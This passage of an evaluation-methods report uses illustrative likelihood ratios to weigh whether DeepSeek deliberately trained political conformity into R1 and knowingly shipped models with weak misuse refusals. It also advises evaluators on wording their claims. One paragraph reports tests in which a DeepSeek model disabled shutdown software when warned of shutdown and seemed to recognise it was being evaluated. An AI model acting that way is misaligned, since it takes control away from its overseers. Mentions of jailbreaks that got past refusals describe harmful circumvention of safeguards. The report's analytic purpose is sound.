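- **Other languages:** censored Chinese text should have little effect on Farsi answers. But once R1 had learned a stock answer, the answer might have spread across languages without anyone intending it.
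- **Withheld facts:** R1 could have learned the facts from English web pages in either case.
- **Chinese slant:** censored text predicts a large gap between Chinese and English. A developer that trained for official answers in every language would expect a smaller one.

Evidence beyond the prompts that Naseh and colleagues selected also supports the ratio of 2 for other languages. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) drew its prompts from Wikipedia pages and found that DeepSeek refused 31.4% of sensitive Chinese topics in English and 30.5% in Chinese, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Refusal rates alone don't show whether the refusals came from the weights or a filter, so this result doesn't raise the ratio.

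The ratio for the Claude requests has to allow for the possibility that Anthropic was wrong. Suppose that DeepSeek's staff would make such requests with a probability of 0.4 if they were training for conformity and 0.05 if they weren't. If outsiders could see the requests, the ratio would be 8. But they can see only Anthropic's report. Suppose Anthropic would publish such requests half the time if they happened, and would make the claim by mistake 2% of the time if they didn't. The probability of the report is then:

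- if deliberate, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.212
- if accidental, 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044

The ratio falls from 8 to 4.8, or about 5.

Multiplying the five ratios gives 4 × 2 × 1.25 × 0.5 × 5 = 25. With prior odds of 2 to 1, the odds become 50 to 1, a probability of about 98% that DeepSeek trained political conformity into the weights on purpose.

The calculation leaves out several findings because their ratios are close to 1. Quelle and colleagues found that V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of harmless political claims but only 18% of claims critical of China, but a host's filter could have produced that gap. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed on 30 sensitive prompts that their Communist Party feature affects answers, but that feature probably came from Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's six small distilled models almost never give template answers, which also fits both hypotheses, because neither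 a decision late in R1's training nor anything R1 had picked up from V3's pretraining would have reached those models.

### Sceptical ratios, and no Anthropic report

A sceptic might think that the empty reasoning markers began as an innocent habit and that stock answers spread easily between languages. She might also suspect that Anthropic misread the requests or described them to suit its case for export controls. If the chance of a mistaken claim is 20% instead of 2%, the ratio for the Claude requests falls to (0.20 + 0.12) ÷ (0.025 + 0.19), or about 1.5.

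| | First ratios | Sceptical ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Template answers | 4 | 2 |
| Other languages | 2 | 1.25 |
| Withheld facts | 1.25 | 1 |
| Chinese slant | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude requests | 5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 25 | 1.5 |
| Odds with the 2 to 1 prior | 50 to 1 (98%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| Odds without the Claude requests | 10 to 1 (91%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

Deliberate training is more likely than not in all four cases, but concluding that it is nearly certain requires accepting the first set of ratios. Dropping Anthropic's report lowers the probability from 98% to 91%, much less than doubting everything at once does.

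Without the Claude requests, the sceptic's other four ratios multiply to exactly 1, so the testers' findings leave her at her prior of 67%. If she also thought the law was no evidence either way and started at even odds, she would finish at even odds. Someone who accepts the first ratios but rejects Anthropic's report would need a prior below 1 to 5 to end up thinking the training was accidental.

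Testing V3-Base, the model before post-training, could change the odds more than any of these adjustments. Suppose V3-Base already continued Farsi texts about Taiwan with the official line, and that this result had a probability of 0.05 if the conformity was deliberate and 0.5 if it was accidental. The likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and odds of 10 to 1 would fall to 1 to 1.

### Common errors in combining findings

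**Correlated findings.** Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier findings into account. For two findings, the combined ratio is the ratio for the first times the ratio for the second given the first. If the second finding would follow from the first under either hypothesis, its ratio given the first is 1, however striking it looks alone.

Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 prompts to R1 in four languages, and to V3 and the six distilled models. Counting R1's template answers in English, Chinese, Korean and Farsi as four independent findings, each with a ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. The first calculation above gives the template answers and their spread to other languages a combined ratio of only 8. With prior odds of 2 to 1, this mistake would produce odds of 512 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

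Later papers can make this worse. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* repeats Naseh and colleagues' finding in its review of earlier research. A reader who counted it as a fifth finding would reach 2,048 to 1 without any new test of R1. DeepSeek's models account for 15 of the 18 refusals by Chinese models that remained in the financial benchmark, but those 15 are five refusals repeated across three models and probably come from one filter.

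Suppose there is an 80% chance that regulation contributed to the official answers and a 90% chance that censored text did. Both can be true, so the two figures don't have to add up to 100%. Treating the explanations as exclusive would mean dividing each figure by 1.7, which gives 47% for regulation and 53% for censored text. That would lower the estimate for regulation by 33 points without any evidence against it.

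The same error affects the ratio for the Chinese slant. The slant is good evidence that censored text contributed to it, but weaker evidence that nobody also trained the model for conformity. A ratio of 0.5 therefore favors the accidental hypothesis too much.

**Updating on selectively published results.** Suppose a test reports a flaw 80% of the time when a model has it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A flaw reported by one such test has a likelihood ratio of 4, even if the evaluator would not have published a clean result. But the ratio falls if the evaluator runs five independent versions, with different questions or scoring, and publishes only the worst result. The chance that at least one version reports a flaw is 1 − 0.2^5, or nearly 100%, if the flaw is real and 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, if it isn't, so the published result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

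Readers usually can't tell how many versions of a test a firm ran, so its incentives matter. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two firms, Interpretic AI and Hirundo, that each reported a flaw in a Qwen model and released a modified version. By 1 November 2026 it had found no independent replication of either result. CBS News brought Hirundo's research to a wide audience in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, which called Qwen "programmed for censorship". CBS also put some questions to Qwen and got official answers, which is a partial check, but its story mostly repeats Hirundo's finding.

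Evaluators who publish mixed results deserve more weight. Ozerov sells evaluations through his company, Vals AI, but he answered the question in his title with "It's complicated." CAISI also published mixed scores for R1, which counts in CAISI's favour.

### Were weak misuse refusals accepted knowingly?

The evidence that DeepSeek knew about the weakness is strong for models after R1. According to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*, the company's own evaluation found R1 "relatively unsafe" without extra layers of risk management. DeepSeek also says it assesses model safety and runs red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It doesn't say which models it tested or what it found, so this statement can't show what the company knew when it released R1.

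It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek accepted weak refusals as good enough or tried to strengthen them and fell short. The prior odds are even, and the numbers are again illustrative.

| Finding | Probability if accepted | Probability if tried and fell short | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 failed many plain requests, although better training was cheap | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| A public jailbreak for V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
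| V4 Pro refused every plain harmful request | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The product is 1.2, which gives a probability of about 55% that DeepSeek accepted the weakness. Doubling any one ratio would raise this to 71%, and halving one would lower it to 38%. In the calculation about politics, doubling or halving any one ratio would not move the probability across 50%.

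The last ratio is close to 1 because the tests mostly covered how the model behaves as an agent, which is only loosely related to misuse refusal. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun, a Chinese AI safety company, ran 34 evaluations without funding from DeepSeek. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun said the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

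Even if DeepSeek accepted the weakness, its main reason is hard to identify. Safety may have been a low priority, the company may have relied on the filter in its own service, or it may have believed that deployers should supply the safeguards. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for three results under each reason.

| Result | Low priority | Reliance on the filter | Deployer responsibility |
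|---|---|---|---|
| R1's weights gave way to jailbreaks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R1 with risk control resisted them in DeepSeek's own tests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| V4 Pro gave way to them through the API | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.315 | 0.243 | 0.315 |

If the three reasons were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after the three results would be 36%, 28% and 36%. The first result, which evaluators have measured most often, doesn't help distinguish the reasons. The other two shift the probabilities in opposite directions. Running the same jailbreaks in DeepSeek's consumer app would be more useful, because a company that relied on its filter would be much more likely to block them there than one that gave safety a low priority.

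DeepSeek's public statements are also inconclusive. Its account of its training methods says that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people use it. This fits a belief that deployers are responsible, but a company that cared little about misuse might say the same.

The December 2026 policy is evidence against that belief. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the policy says openness is not itself a risk, but that DeepSeek won't publish the weights of a model that matches or exceeds the leading models in a risk area unless analysis shows an adequate safety margin.

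By 4 December, however, a day after publication, the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. 观察者网 relied on copies users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been revising the text or may have reconsidered the policy, so neither the policy nor its withdrawal counts for much in the calculation.

### Wording for an evaluator's report

A report should claim no more than its evidence supports. Haselhorst and colleagues follow this principle when they "stop short of asserting deliberate installation" of Qwen's sensitivity to Chinese politics. CBS, by contrast, inferred intent from the model's answers when it used the phrase "programmed for censorship".

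The next table gives suggested wording for each claim, using DeepSeek as the example. The percentages for deliberate training come from the illustrative ratios above, so evaluators should replace them with their own.

| Claim | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The model does X | DeepSeek R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, refused five of our questions about Kweichow Moutai. We did not test the downloaded weights, so a filter may have caused the refusals. |
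| Training caused X | We ran R1-0528 on our own servers, without DeepSeek's filters. It repeated 25.7% of official talking points in Chinese and 15.9% in English. Something in its training caused this. |
| The developer knew of X and shipped the model anyway | DeepSeek's own tests found that R1 without risk control gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of questions with jailbreaks. It later released V4 Pro, which also gave way to known jailbreaks. We do not know how hard it tried to prevent this. |
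| The developer trained for X | We think DeepSeek probably trained R1 to give official answers. Our estimate ranges from 67% to 98%, depending on how we weigh the findings. We have not seen the training data. |
| It trained for X because the state required it | Chinese rules gave DeepSeek a reason to train R1 this way. We cannot tell whether it would have done so without them. |
| It wants X for its own sake | Our tests cannot show whether anyone at DeepSeek agrees with the official answers. |

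The first example names the service as well as the model because the financial benchmark showed that an intermediary host can hide a developer's filter. The benchmark paper concludes that evaluators should attribute refusals to the combination of model and access route.

Evaluators should also state which conditions they tested because, as Santos-Grueiro argues, the results don't show what the model would do under other conditions. If the model seemed to recognise the test, they should note that beside the score. An evaluator that sells a corrected version of the model should disclose that there too, along with how many other tests it ran but didn't publish.
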